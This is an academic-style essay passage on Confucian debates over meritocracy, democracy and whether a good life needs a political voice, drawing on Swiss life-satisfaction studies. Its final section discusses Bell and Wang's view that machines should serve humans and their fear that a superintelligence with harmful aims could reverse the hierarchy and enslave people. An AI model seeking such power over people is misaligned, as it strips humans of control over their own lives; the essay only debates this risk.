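Sungmoon Kim, a political philosopher at City University of Hong Kong, calls for more equality than Angle does. He attacked the meritocrats' elitism in a 2013 article, *To Become a Confucian Democratic Citizen*. In the introduction to his book *Public Reason Confucianism* (Kim 2016), he argues that the meritocrats' position gives them no good reason to care about democracy.

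Kim says that most Confucian meritocrats are perfectionists. They believe that there is an objectively good life, that the highest aim of politics is to promote it, and that the state may therefore encourage a Confucian way of living without force. They also believe that leaders of superior ability and virtue should do this. On this view, democracy is useful at best, and unimportant if such leaders can promote the good life without it.

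Kim asks why these writers keep any elections. If only results matter and wise leaders produce the best results, a benevolent king would be simpler. If the leaders need watching, unelected judges or officials could do it. And if ordinary citizens have to hold the wise to account, it is unclear why anyone should set meritocracy against democracy.

These questions are hardest for a meritocrat who values elections only for the policies they produce. Chan can answer some of them because he also values elections as a way for people to show that they willingly accept their rulers. Kim discusses another answer for perfectionists, which comes from Steven Wall. Wall distinguishes the tasks of government, which are the problems citizens need it to solve, from the effects of governing, which are all the other ways it affects people. A vote might then be worth having because it builds common citizenship,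 even if it does not help government carry out its tasks.

Wall's distinction helps place Angle, since moral growth through participation would be one of the effects of governing. But Wall still judges every procedure by its consequences, and Kim doubts that democracy is safe if it is justified only in that way. He argues that once a perfectionist state gives power to an unelected elite, the elite's authority gradually weakens institutions that have only a practical justification. This is a prediction about how such states would develop, and the long survival of an indirectly chosen American Senate suggests that the process is not inevitable.

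Kim himself thinks that under modern conditions, in which people live differently, hold different values and disagree about morality, democracy has value apart from its results. He treats popular sovereignty, political equality and the right to participate as belonging together. He says it would be arbitrary to give each person one vote while denying the political equality that makes sense of that rule. He bases the right to participate on respect for every citizen's dignity and for their material and moral interests.

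This argument is about what citizens owe one another, so it could succeed even if voting had no effect on anyone's character. A retired fisherman who ignores politics may be as kind and honest as his neighbour who votes. Kim would say that a state that gave only the neighbour a vote would wrong the fisherman. His argument therefore supports equal votes, competitive elections and a civil society in which people can organise and object, but it does not show that using these rights is part of virtue.

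At a 2017 roundtable in Hong Kong, whose transcript Angle edited as *The Future of Confucian Political Philosophy*, Chan rejected the moral right to vote, popular sovereignty and political equality as philosophically problematic. He suspected that they may also encourage complacency and an inflated sense of entitlement in citizens. He would rather treat political rights as responsibilities, so that a citizen holds her vote for the good of others, much as a magistrate holds his office. But a magistrate who misuses his office can lose it, so Chan would need to explain why careless voters should keep their votes.

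### Kim on responsibility and active citizenship

Kim has since put responsibility at the centre of his own theory. *A Confucian theory of power* (Kim, 2026) derives from it both a "responsibility meritocracy" and a "Confucian active citizenship", in the context of structural injustice in East Asia. Structural injustice is harm that arises from the ordinary behaviour of many people, even if none of them intended it. For example, rents in a city may rise until its cleaners sleep in their cars, even though every landlord charged only the market price.

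Kim's talk on the same theory, *Confucian Power as Responsibility*, describes an active exercise of responsibility that "defies a simple causal reasoning". People can be responsible for relieving harms they did not cause, as Yu was responsible for relieving the flood. Kim thinks this understanding of power also explains why Confucian political theory paid so little attention to the separation of powers and constitutionalism. Mou's idea of self-restriction was an attempt to fill that gap.

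The argument from active citizenship comes closer than the argument from dignity to making participation part of virtue. If a good person acts on her responsibilities, and some of them concern harms that only collective action can relieve, then she will work with others to change the rules. A shopkeeper who gives the cleaners blankets is kind to them, but her gift doesn't lower the rents. She could do more by joining a tenants' campaign or speaking at a council meeting. But this is participation through advice and criticism, which she could do without a vote if the government allowed it.

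### Tan and democracy as a way of life

Sor-hoon Tan's *Confucian Democracy* (2003) argues for political participation by drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952). Dewey saw democracy as a way of living together as well as a form of government, and thought that everyone in a democratic community takes part in forming the values that regulate their common life. Tan combines this with the Confucian view that people become who they are through their relationships. If people grow by taking part in their communities, a government that does everything for them deprives them of part of their good, so a government that serves the people must also be run by them.

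On this Deweyan view, participation is part of a good life because growing and taking part are largely the same activity. But the argument applies to families, schools and workplaces as well as the state, so it does not give voting a special place. A member of a fishing cooperative who helps set its rules gets much of what Dewey had in mind. Kim observes that two other Deweyan Confucians, David Hall and Roger Ames, condone political meritocracy despite their strong commitment to universal participation. A Deweyan who cares most about local communities can apparently leave the highest offices of the state to able people.

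### Whether the classics support the meritocrats

The political theorist Yutang Jin challenges the meritocrats' reading of the early texts. His doctoral thesis, *Confucian Justification of Leadership Democracy* (2021), describes three readings. Some intellectual historians find a hierarchy in which rulers look after the people to keep the state stable. The meritocrats think that the purpose of government is the people's welfare, but they agree with these historians that the texts give ordinary people no meaningful say. Confucian democrats admit that the texts are often elitist but still think that their values require democracy.

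Jin defends a version of the democratic reading by separating ethics from politics. Confucian ethics sets severe standards that the elite apply to themselves, whereas Confucian politics sets rules for everyone and must respect the choices of people who have not reached those standards. A *junzi* may rise before dawn to study and refuse every gift, but this does not entitle him to govern neighbours who don't want him. Jin combines the Mencian idea of popular approval with the respect that he thinks Confucians owed to ordinary people's natural dispositions. He calls the resulting system "leadership democracy", a term he borrows from the German sociologist Max Weber. In it, an elite governs, and the people choose that elite in free and fair elections.

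Jin (2021) argues in *Classic Confucian Thought and Political Meritocracy* that the political division of labour proposed by Bell, Bai and the Chinese scholar Kang Xiaoguang does not fit what the classics say about voluntariness and political authority. Mencius divides labour between farmers and rulers but leaves open who should choose the rulers. Jin can therefore accept specialised rulers and still call for voters to choose them.

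Jin's reading also has limits, because Mencius cared whether the people accepted a ruler but never proposed that they vote for one. Elections are a modern way of carrying out his idea. They also serve a different purpose from the public role Angle describes. Jin wants voters to approve their leaders, but doing so every few years gives them little training in judgement. His argument is closest to Chan's condition of willing acceptance and does not make participation part of virtue.

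### Whether active citizenship asks too much

The meritocrats first reply that most people have no time for public life. Bai doubts that people who work long hours can study public affairs properly. Angle takes up this difficulty himself in *Is Confucian Active Citizenship Too Demanding?*. *New Book*, a notice on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, lists the piece among the responses in Kim's 2026 volume.

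Angle has written several recent works on what participation involves. Angle (2026) lists *The Inclusive Scope of Confucian Participation: A Restatement* as forthcoming in *Dao*. Another article, *Confucian Nei-Wai Citizenship*, has appeared in the *Journal of International Political Theory*, as he announced on Warp, Weft, and Way's *Comparative philosophy* page. *Nei* and *wai* mean inner and outer, and Confucians have long used them for the cultivation of character and for action in the world. They summed up their ideal as being a sage inwardly and a king outwardly. Kings and ministers held most of the outer role, so a citizenship that included both would have to give some of that role to everyone else.

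Critics who say that political participation is part of being good demand more of people than critics who say it only helps them become good. On the weaker view, a nurse who works nights and looks after a father with dementia may get the same help from her work on the ward, where she deals with strangers every day. On the stronger view, she is missing something if she takes no part in politics, however well she cares for her patients and her father. The stronger view would do more damage to the meritocrats' case, but it also sets a standard that is harder for her to meet.

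Angle's premises allow him to ask less of people, since everyone needs a public role but not an equal one. The nurse might sit on a hospital committee once a month. His premises also suggest an answer to Bai, who treats long working hours as a reason to limit the political power of the people who work them. Angle thinks that Confucians should care about the social and economic conditions in which people develop, so if long hours keep people out of public life, that is a reason to shorten the hours.

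A Confucian democrat could also say that Confucian ideals have always been demanding. Confucius said that even the sage emperors fell short of bringing comfort to all the people, and nobody concludes that comforting the people is a bad ideal. But if active citizenship belongs to an ideal that almost nobody reaches, a person can fall short of it and still live well, as most people who fall short of sagehood do. The meritocrats could accept that without changing their view.

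### Whether the ideal is foreign

Bell traces active citizenship to ancient Greece and contrasts it with a Confucian tradition that puts the family before the polis. Bai criticizes Mou and the other New Confucians who worked outside mainland China. He finds their attempts to derive democracy from Confucianism forced, and he does not want Confucians to be cheerleaders for liberal democracy.

Angle concedes part of this. At the 2017 roundtable he said that most people think of Confucianism as progressive in at most one community, that of English-speaking specialists in Confucian political philosophy. He did not think that most Chinese-speaking specialists in Confucianism saw it that way. He said the label "liberal Confucianism" makes matters worse because it exposes people like him to the charge of simply being liberals. In *Replacing Liberal Confucianism with Progressive Confucianism*, he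 urges even some who have been content with the label to drop it.

Angle denies, however, that a new conclusion must be foreign to Confucianism. In Wesleyan University's *Angle's New Book Debates Critical Questions About Confucianism* (2025), he says that Confucianism has always developed in response to changes in society, and that Confucians should embrace gender equality "for Confucian reasons" and not because Western feminists tell them to. The comparison is awkward for Bai, whose own book includes a Confucian argument for gender equality. The examination system excluded women for its whole history, so Bai too accepts that Confucians can reject a long-standing practice on Confucian grounds. He can still say that the Confucian grounds for gender equality are better than those for political participation, but he then has to answer Angle's argument about moral growth on its merits rather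 than dismiss it as foreign.

Dongxian Jiang, in *Defending Constitutional Democracy on Confucian Terms*, argues that endless debate about the texts and what counts as Confucian draws attention away from political oppression in China, and that progressive Confucians should defend constitutional democracy on grounds that do not depend on Confucianism. That may be good advice for someone trying to change China's constitution, but it would not help with the narrower question of whether Confucian virtue needs a public role, which only an argument about Confucian virtue can answer.

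### Whether family and village are enough

The remaining reply is that people can find all the moral training they need close to home. Confucius said that being a good son and brother is already a way of engaging in government, and Bell's model adds elections for village leaders. Angle answers the point about the family with an argument about women. Confucian societies confined women to family life, and he thinks this limited the virtue they could reach. This is a philosophical claim about which virtues are possible in private life, and it would be stronger with evidence about what women who later gained a public role learned from it.

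Angle cannot easily dismiss village politics. A villager who helps to decide where a well should go has to weigh the needs of other households, which is the kind of practice Angle asks for, and his premises do not require the public goals to be national. Kim can object that the villager still has no equal say over the laws she lives under. Angle would have to rely on Mou's idea of self-restriction. If officials in the capital can cancel the village election whenever it displeases them, the villager's public role depends on their good character, and self-restriction requires them to accept a law that protects that role.

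## Where the two sides part, and the evidence on living well without a vote

Suppose Lin, a retired primary school teacher who taught for thirty-five years, lives in a village in a well-governed political meritocracy. She looks after her parents, who are both nearly ninety. Every few years she votes for the village head. When the county planned to close the village school, she petitioned the education office, and an official came, listened to her and explained why the county would close it anyway. Her pension arrives on time and the clinic is good. She can't vote for the national leaders or remove them, and she says this doesn't bother her.

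Mill, Chan and Angle would all admire much of Lin's life, and none of them thinks Lin needs high office. Judging by their arguments, though, each would find something missing.

Mill would say she lacks a voice in the ultimate control of the state. Her village vote gives her some of the practice he recommends, but he would expect her interest in public affairs to extend roughly as far as her vote does. He would add that she can petition only as long as her rulers allow it.

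Chan would find most of his three constituents of a good life in Lin's life. She has enough to live on, has spent decades forming her character, and is close to her family. But she has no reliable way to show that she accepts her rulers willingly, because her silence looks the same whether she trusts them or has just grown used to them.

Angle would ask whether Lin has a real part in shaping public goals and whether the law protects that part. Village elections might be enough, as long as the county cannot cancel them at will.

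A meritocrat such as Bell could reply that Lin has everything she needs to live well. The two sides disagree about which capacities a good life requires, and whether people can exercise them through family, work, ritual and local affairs. They also disagree about whether a political voice is itself part of living well, and whether Lin's contentment is evidence that she can live well without one.

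### Which capacities a good life needs

Both sides want Lin to be kind, honest and fair. Mill also wants her to understand public affairs and to be in the habit of changing what she dislikes instead of putting up with it. Lin knows a great deal about how children learn to read and almost nothing about how her country pays for its railways. Mill thinks this ignorance is a loss to her, but nothing on Chan's list plainly requires her to know about railways.

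One reason to side with Chan is that different people need different things to live well. In *Political Liberty*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2012) argues that a good life depends on a person's capacities, abilities, dispositions and desires. He says the contemplative life is valuable for him but is not therefore the highest life for everybody.

Mill could answer that government is a special case because nobody can avoid it. Lin can live happily without knowing how to mend a pipe, because she can hire a plumber and try another if the pipe still leaks. She can't change her government that way, and it makes decisions about her pension, her parents' medicine and the village school. Without some understanding of public affairs, she can't tell whether her state is still well governed. This gives her a good reason to want that understanding as a means to a good life, but Mill thought it was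 also part of one.

No survey can settle what a good life needs, since it would only show what people believe. But facts could narrow the disagreement. Researchers might find that people who know little about public affairs also manage their private affairs worse, perhaps because they are slower to notice that a hospital is neglecting their parents. Chan would then have reasons of his own to worry about Lin's ignorance. If there were no such effect, Mill would have to defend public understanding as worth having for its own sake.

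### Whether private and village life exercise them

Lin's work demanded more of her than Mill thought most work did. For years she divided her attention among forty children, nearly all of them other people's, and had to be as fair to the ones she disliked as to her favourites. She has also learned from ritual. When her uncle died, she helped arrange the funeral, and had to find places for two cousins who had not spoken in years and make sure nobody shamed the poorest branch of the family over its small gift. In village meetings she has had to decide whether a neighbour's flooded yard matters more than a road that would help everyone a little.

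Suppose the government could build a reservoir to water the fields in Lin's village, but doing so would flood a valley sixty miles away. Everyone who votes in the village would gain, and nobody from the valley votes there. Taking part in village politics might make Lin better at defending her village without making her think about the valley. A national election would at least put both places in the same electorate, although she could still vote for the reservoir. Bell complains that voters neglect foreigners and future generations, and villagers can neglect people in a distant valley in the same way.

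How much Lin learns also depends on how village elections actually work. According to Bell, China's anti-corruption campaign hardly tries to stop vote-buying unless the abuses become widely known. The Party also limits the power of elected village heads, for instance by appointing a party secretary from above as a counterweight. If Lin's neighbours sell their votes, or if an appointed secretary makes the decisions, she gets little practice from the election.

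Studies of whether participation teaches civic skills bear on this disagreement only if they compare voting with activities such as teaching, caring and village politics, rather than with inactivity. A government could run a better test by inviting volunteers to join a regional planning panel and choosing the members by lot. A year later, researchers would ask all the volunteers, whether or not they were chosen, to settle disputes like the one over the reservoir. If the panel members took losses like the valley's more seriously than the teachers and nurses who were not chosen, Mill and Angle would have good evidence that private life lacks something that a share in ruling provides.

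### Whether a political voice is part of living well

Brennan argues in his essay that political liberties are worth little to most people. He uses "political liberties" to mean only the rights to vote and to run for office. He counts political speech and assembly as civil liberties and takes no position on their value, so his argument does not apply to Lin's right to petition.

Brennan asks only how bad it would be for a typical person to lose political rights such as the vote. He leaves aside whether universal suffrage benefits society as a whole. It might do so even if each person's own vote were worth little to her, just as people benefit from everyone's freedom to do physics although most of them will never use it. He also leaves aside whether justice entitles citizens to vote, which it might even if voting did nothing for them.

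Aristotle suggested that holding and using political rights is part of flourishing. Brennan thinks this is true of some people. He imagines Bob, who ran for class president as a boy, worked his way up to state senator and dreams of becoming governor. Politics is central to Bob's idea of a good life. He also imagines Amy, a pet groomer who saved up to open her own business. Politics may rightly play no significant role in her life, and Brennan says calling her life stunted unless she takes part in it is "not only inaccurate, but offensive".

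Lin is more like Amy than like Bob, with a classroom instead of a shop. Brennan's examples are convincing against the view that every good life includes political activity, but less convincing about rights that a person has and doesn't use. González-Ricoy and Queralt (2018), in *Political Liberties and Social Equality*, give the example of Spain's anarchists, who despised elections but voted in large numbers in 1936, when the republic's survival was at stake. A right can therefore matter to someone who hopes never to need it, and Lin has no such right at the national level. Still, an unused right is a kind of insurance, which makes it a means of protecting a good life.

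Brennan takes more seriously the American philosopher John Rawls's argument that people who lack political liberties tend to lose other people's respect and their own. He calls this the strongest argument for the personal value of these liberties, and he agrees that people look down on those who cannot vote, but he thinks they are wrong to do so. He imagines a society that treats a red scarf from the government as the sign of full membership. If the government denied scarves only to homosexuals, they would be right to protest, yet the scarves would matter only because of a silly convention. Brennan thinks we should give up the similar convention that ties respect to political power, and regard the vote as something like a hairdressing licence.

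Steven Wall doubts Rawls's argument for a different reason. According to González-Ricoy and Queralt's summary of his 2006 article on Rawls, Wall argues that other arrangements, such as equal civil liberties and a fair share of wealth, may secure equal status just as well. If he is right, Lin's pension and her freedom to speak could give her all the standing she needs.

González-Ricoy and Queralt reply that votes differ from scarves because votes confer power. Political decisions affect people's most basic interests, officials can enforce them with guns, and people can escape them only by emigrating. Where only men vote, men can impose their will on women, whatever people think a vote symbolises. A society could also abolish scarves, but not political decisions, which others will make if citizens don't.

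This reply also bears on a comparison Confucians might draw between ruling and teaching. Lin had power over her pupils without making them her social inferiors. González-Ricoy and Queralt accept that teachers, doctors and employers can have such power without doing harm, because people can usually leave them and the law can overrule them. Lin's pupils could change schools and eventually grew up, but she will be subject to her government for the rest of her life.

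González-Ricoy and Queralt accept Brennan's point that a single vote almost never decides a large election, but they think a voter's status comes from her share in what voters can do together. If a government withdrew the licences of one scientist in a hundred, the country's research would hardly suffer, but those scientists would lose their standing as scientists.

They also argue that it matters how many other people have the vote. In a society of a hundred people where everyone but John can vote, John is below everybody else. If a new law leaves only thirty voters, his position improves because most people now lack the vote too, though the society has become more unequal. Lin's case resembles John's after the change, because none of her neighbours has a national vote either. She is below only the officials who choose the leaders, and lacking a vote does not single her out as the examination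 rules singled out women.

*Democracy and Social Equality* uses a series of cases to argue that inequality of power is at best contingently related to social inequality. Li (2022) rejects Wall's argument for giving some citizens more votes than others, arguing that equal citizenship includes people's interest in being equal authors of their political community.

Even if Wall's critics are right that Lin has a lower status, they still need to show that her life is worse. González-Ricoy and Queralt assume that social equality is valuable and leave open why. A Confucian may not accept that equality is part of a good life, since the relationships Confucians value most, such as those between parents and children, are unequal. Chan's idea of willing acceptance gives a Confucian a better argument, since it suggests that Lin's rulers have left something out by never asking her.

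Evidence can help with only part of this disagreement. González-Ricoy and Queralt say that people without votes have a reason to feel inferior whether or not they do feel inferior, so no measure of feelings could disprove this claim. But researchers can find out whether people with fewer political rights are less satisfied with their lives.

### Political rights and life satisfaction in Switzerland

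Switzerland offers useful evidence because its 26 cantons, or states, give citizens different rights to challenge laws and spending by popular vote. The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported in *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000) that people in cantons with stronger direct democracy were considerably more satisfied with their lives. This could be because people valued having a say, or because their votes produced better government.

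To separate these explanations, *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) compares citizens with resident foreigners, who share in the results of good government but cannot vote. If strong political rights raise citizens' satisfaction more than foreigners', the difference might measure the value of having a say.

Their data came from interviews with 6,124 residents between 1992 and 1994, who rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. They scored each canton's political rights from 1 to 6, according to such things as how many signatures citizens needed to force a referendum and how long they had to collect them. Geneva had the lowest score, 1.75, and Basel-Landschaft the highest, 5.69. The average satisfaction scores were as follows:

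| | Weak political rights | Strong political rights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss citizens | 8.18 | 8.40 | +0.23 |
| Resident foreigners | 7.63 | 7.60 | −0.02 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The important figure is the 0.25 in the bottom corner, which is how much wider the gap between citizens and foreigners was where political rights were stronger. The evidence for this difference is not very strong, because if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large 5% to 10% of the time.

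Frey and Stutzer then controlled for age, health, income, employment, membership of associations, city living and the main language of the canton. Each extra point on the scale of rights was associated with a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the share of citizens who were completely satisfied. The rise was 2.3 points smaller for foreigners, so Frey and Stutzer attributed about two thirds of the benefit to having a say and one third to better results. The part attributed to having a say made a difference of about 9 percentage points between Geneva and Basel-Landschaft, more than the 6.5-point difference between the highest and lowest income groups.

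They found no such benefit from actual voting. Turnout in 45 national ballots had no clear relationship with satisfaction. This is a weak test because they measured turnout by canton, not by individual. They also point out that people choose whether to vote, so voters and non-voters may each be doing what suits them. If the result holds, it suggests people benefit from having political rights even when they don't use them. That fits the arguments about status and insurance better than Mill's argument about training, although Mill was writing about people's capacities, which satisfaction measures poorly.

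Frey and Stutzer's method depends on the assumption, which they state openly, that cantons with strong political rights treat foreigners no worse than other cantons do. They defend this assumption by noting that the national government makes nearly all the rules on foreigners' economic rights. But if citizens in cantons with strong rights used their votes against foreigners, or were less welcoming, the gap would widen for reasons unrelated to the value of having a say.

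### Later tests of the Swiss result

A reanalysis with newer data did not confirm the finding. In *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008) used the Swiss Household Panel, which interviews the same people every year, and paid closer attention to language and religion. They found no robust link between direct democracy and life satisfaction once they accounted for language, and no effect within language groups.

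Language matters because it overlaps with political rights. The five cantons with the lowest scores on Frey and Stutzer's scale are all mainly French- or Italian-speaking. If people in those cantons differ from German speakers in how they see their lives or answer questions about them, a cultural difference could look like an effect of referendums.

Frey and Stutzer had allowed for language too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Justina Fischer's dissertation, *The Impact of Direct Democracy on Society* (2005), which includes an earlier version of the reanalysis, follows 3,301 people from 2000 to 2002, for a total of 9,903 observations. Fischer notes that the survey Frey and Stutzer used deliberately included extra elderly and poor people, and that two reasonable ways of correcting for this can lead to quite different results, which makes any finding that depends on the choice of correction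 fragile.

Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2011) ran a third test with a 2006 survey in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*. They criticised both earlier teams for not properly accounting for the institutions that people in the same canton share, a flaw that tends to exaggerate the effect of those institutions. They found no substantial effect of direct democracy on life satisfaction, and very little evidence that people who are satisfied with their democracy are more satisfied with their lives.

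They did find some evidence that people think better of their democracy where citizens often use their rights rather than merely have them. Swissinfo's *Democracy gives more satisfaction even if not used* reports the opposite, that having the rights matters more for satisfaction with democracy than using them. Both findings concern how people judge their political system, not how well their own lives are going.

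The later studies make it doubtful that stronger referendum rights raise life satisfaction in Switzerland, but they do not show that Lin loses nothing by having no national vote. Every Swiss citizen can vote in national elections, so these studies compare people with many political rights to people with even more. Fischer observes that all the cantons are extremely democratic by international standards.

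Switzerland's foreign residents are closer to Lin's situation, and their average satisfaction of about 7.6 out of 10 shows that people can be fairly satisfied without a vote where they live. But many of them chose to move there, and some could still vote in their home countries. They also live under a government that their Swiss neighbours can remove, while nobody in Lin's village can remove hers.

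Better evidence could come from people who gain political rights without seeking them. Frey and Stutzer mention that spouses and children become Swiss citizens more or less automatically once the head of the household decides to apply. Researchers could follow these family members for several years before and after they become citizens. But citizenship also brings security and a passport, so the cleanest test would be to study a place that gave long-settled foreigners only the vote.

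### What people in East Asia say they want

Bell's claim that East Asians value democracy for its results rests on surveys. He also says that in China the ideal of political meritocracy has much wider support than the ideal of electing leaders. He gives no figures in either passage. The Asian Barometer, a group of surveys covering East and Southeast Asia, is an obvious source for checking such claims, but the answers need careful reading.

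Someone who says that democracy means good government is explaining how she uses the word, and she might still be furious if the government cancelled an election. If a pollster asked Lin whether fair elections or a smaller gap between rich and poor was more essential to democracy, she might choose the smaller gap because she remembers pupils who came to school hungry. She might still want both.

It would be more useful to ask people what they would give up. South Koreans and Taiwanese, who have national elections, might also put results first but refuse to give up the vote for a much higher income. Bell could not then infer from their idea of democracy that they would be content without voting. If they readily accepted the money, his case would be much stronger. Asking the same question in China would help show whether the answers depend on a shared culture or on the institutions people are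 used to.

Another problem with surveys in China is that people may not feel free to criticise their government. Bell accepts this in a different context. When Jean-Marc Coicaud, another of his 2017 commentators, argued that China's political system has a crisis of legitimacy, Bell agreed that carefully controlled polls could not show that people endorse the system, and this was one of his reasons for proposing a referendum. If he is right, such polls can't show that people are content to have no vote either.

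Even an honest and accurate survey can show only whether people value their political liberties. Brennan distinguishes this from whether those liberties are valuable to them, which is a question for philosophy. He uses the distinction to argue that people may value the vote too highly, but they may also value it too little.

### Whether contentment counts as evidence

Lin says that she does not miss a national vote. She may have decided, after thinking about it, that she would rather spend the time with her parents. But she may also have stopped wanting a vote because she had no prospect of getting one. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what is available. If Lin's preference is adaptive, her contentment is poor evidence that she has lost nothing.

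The history of coverture gives the objection some force. Under these old English and American laws, a wife's legal identity largely merged into her husband's. González-Ricoy and Queralt say these wives had a reason to see themselves as socially inferior to their husbands, whether or not they did. Few people today would defend coverture on the grounds that many wives were content with it.

However, the same objection applies to any way of life. A Swiss voter who values her referendums grew up in a country that taught her to value them. Bob may love politics because his family praised him whenever he won a school election. If preferences learned from one's surroundings were worthless as evidence, nobody's testimony about how to live would count, including that of people who say they could not bear to lose the vote. A meritocrat can fairly ask why Lin's contentment deserves more suspicion than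 their attachment to voting.

How much weight a preference deserves should depend on how it formed and what keeps it in place. Lin's contentment deserves more weight if she has heard the case for national elections, knows people who vote in them, and could say she wanted them without risking her pension. It deserves less if newspapers are not allowed to discuss the subject. The same questions apply to the Swiss voter. She too may have heard only one side, but she can probably call elections a waste of time without getting into trouble.

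If Lin has adapted her wishes to her options, her wishes should change when her options do. Bell agrees that Singapore became more open mainly because its citizens demanded it, and he expects such demands to grow in China as it modernises. If he is right, some of today's contentment reflects conditions there rather than a settled view of how to live. But new wishes can also be adaptations, since people who get the vote may come to value it simply because they have it.

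The best evidence would come from people who have lived both with and without a national vote. Suppose Lin's daughter emigrates, becomes a citizen of a democracy, votes for fifteen years and then comes home to look after her mother. If she finds that she doesn't miss voting, her contentment is better evidence than Lin's. One emigrant proves little, because people who leave and people who return are both unusual. A large study would need to include people who moved in each direction, since people may feel the loss of a right more sharply than the gain of one.

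## What Confucian writers have said about authority and intelligent machines

The few Confucian writers who have considered machines more capable than people have mostly asked how to keep those machines under control. The main text is the last chapter of *Just Hierarchy* (2020), by Daniel Bell and Wang Pei, a specialist on Daoism. They argue that humans should relate to machines as masters relate to slaves. Although Bell is the best-known defender of government by the able, he wants even the ablest machines to obey humans. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction* (2026), he credits Wang with writing the chapter, but he has defended its conclusion several times in his own name.

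### The case for mastery over machines

*Just Hierarchy* defends five kinds of unequal relationship: between intimates, between citizens, between states, between humans and animals, and between humans and machines. Ziliotti (2021), in *Review of Daniel Bell and Wang Pei, Just Hierarchy*, explains that the argument about machines begins from the claim that they lack consciousness and feelings. If so, making a machine work all night does not wrong it, and a relationship that would be monstrous between people is acceptable with a machine.

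Bell and Wang then ask what people should use machines for. Marx imagined a "higher communism" in which machines would do the necessary labour and people would develop their talents as they pleased. Bell and Wang like the idea of machines doing this labour, but they complain that the Marxist tradition relies too heavily on "the value of free choice" (quoted in First Things' *The Neo-Confucian Bluff*, 2020). A Confucian also cares what people do with their free time, and thinks AI should help them fulfil their "constitutive commitments", the relationships and duties that make them who they are. A robot can help by doing the laundry so that a daughter can spend the afternoon with her father. But a cute robot should not take over all his care, because he may come to believe that it loves him and care more about it than about his children.

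Bell and Wang think that AI will raise only ethical dilemmas in the short and medium term, but that a superintelligence could later reverse the hierarchy between humans and machines. In the Center on National Security's 2020 interview *Just Hierarchies in China and as Model for Other Nations*, Bell said he feared machines that "can make us into their slaves".

Bell and Wang disagree with Marx, who expected the state to wither away once everyone's needs were met and classes had disappeared. In a summary of their book posted on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, they say that a strong state will always be necessary to deal with malevolent AI. Bell later explained, in Lo and Bell (2023), that Marx had not foreseen that AI might surpass human capabilities.

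Finally, they hope the Chinese Communist Party will lead. Companies in Silicon Valley exist to make a profit and will probably resist regulation, whereas the Party "is supposed to serve the people". China should begin by regulating research at home to set an example for other countries.

This is the weakest part of the argument. An organisation that does not seek profit can still seek power, and a government that controlled a superintelligence could use it against its own citizens. Bell's later pessimism about Chinese politics makes this risk harder to dismiss. In a reply to a review by Stephen Angle, he also presented the Party's leadership as a second choice. He wrote that the best outcome would be an enforceable international agreement that came "from the bottom up", but he doubted that this was feasible. He therefore hoped for leadership from a communist party "truly committed to the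 ideal of higher communism", which describes the Party as he would like it to be.

### A machine with feelings

The argument starts from the claim that machines feel nothing, so a machine that did have feelings would need different treatment. Bell and Wang's chapter on animals in *Just Hierarchy* suggests what kind. They say that people owe animals different levels of moral concern, "depending on their capacity to suffer and their relations with human beings" (quoted in Chen 2021). If the same rule applies to machines, people would owe some concern to a machine that could suffer, and more to one that had lived with a family for twenty years. Slavery would no longer be a defensible model, and the nearest one in the book would be the model for animals, which Bell and Wang call subordination without cruelty.

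If a machine had feelings, that would change how people may treat it, but it would still be a subordinate with no authority over them. Similarly, a farmer should not beat his ox, but he does not consult it about when to plant.

A machine's lack of feelings also does not show that it should never have authority. Drivers obey traffic lights, which feel nothing. Bell and Wang could answer that the real authority belongs to the officials who installed the lights. But people could install a much more powerful machine in the same way and let it decide where to build hospitals or how to share out water. The claim about feelings shows that people may use machines as they like, which includes letting them govern.

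Bell has since qualified the comparison with slavery. In his reply to Angle, he said it was "not exact", as he and Wang had acknowledged in a note in the book, and that they might have written about masters and servants instead. He called the comparison an old trope: Aristotle thought slaves would be unnecessary if machines could do their work, and Marx complained that machines enslaved workers under capitalism. The change of word matters more than Bell suggests, because a servant has interests of her own, can expect decent treatment and may quit. The word "servant" would therefore suit machines with feelings much better than machines without them.

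### Why superior ability does not count in a machine's favour

Bell and Wang apply different standards to human officials and machines. A superintelligence would have more of the ability they look for in officials than any human candidate, but under their theory it would have no claim to office.

Bell explained this in the 2020 interview by saying that different relationships need different justifications. Rulers may stand above citizens if they serve the citizens' interests and have their trust. Parents may stand above children partly because the children will grow up and the roles will shift. Machines, he said, "are there to serve us". On this view, superior ability supports a person's claim to office because of what citizens need from their rulers, so it does not necessarily give a person or a machine a claim to stand higher in every other relationship.

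A machine that held office would be in two of these relationships at once, as a machine among humans and as a ruler among citizens. Neither Bell's interviews nor the accounts of the chapter by Ziliotti, Chen and Zhu explain why the rule for machines should then override the rule for rulers. Saying that machines exist to serve us does not settle the question, since Confucians say the same of rulers, and serving people can mean making decisions for them, as a minister does, or carrying out their decisions, as a slave does.

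Bell and Wang's fear that the master-slave relation could be reversed is a better reason. They require officials to have virtue as well as ability, so a superintelligence with harmful aims of its own would be unfit for office however able it was. But this objection applies only to machines with bad aims, while the master-slave rule covers every machine.

### Power without higher rank

Ziliotti, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, doubts that Bell and Wang have justified social hierarchy. Bell and Wang define a hierarchy as a relation in which some people rank above others, but she says many of their arguments support only an unequal distribution of decision-making power. Voters lend their leaders great power without regarding them as superior beings. A family may need someone to make the final decision when its members disagree, but that person need not have a higher status than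 the rest.

Ziliotti's best example comes from the book's own account of old age, where Bell and Wang say that adult children and elderly parents often reverse roles. If authority brought higher rank, a woman who took over her father's finances would become his moral superior. Ziliotti finds this disturbing and doesn't think Bell and Wang intend it. She suggests that Confucians could keep their respect for deference and divided responsibilities without ranking people.

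Ziliotti writes about relations among humans, but the distinction matters for machines too. A family might let a machine manage a grandmother's medicines, and follow its instructions, without thinking that the machine matters more than she does. So a person can believe that humans have a higher moral standing than any machine and still hand most decisions over to machines. Talk of masters and slaves obscures this possibility, because a master has both the higher standing and the power to decide.

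### Care and reciprocity

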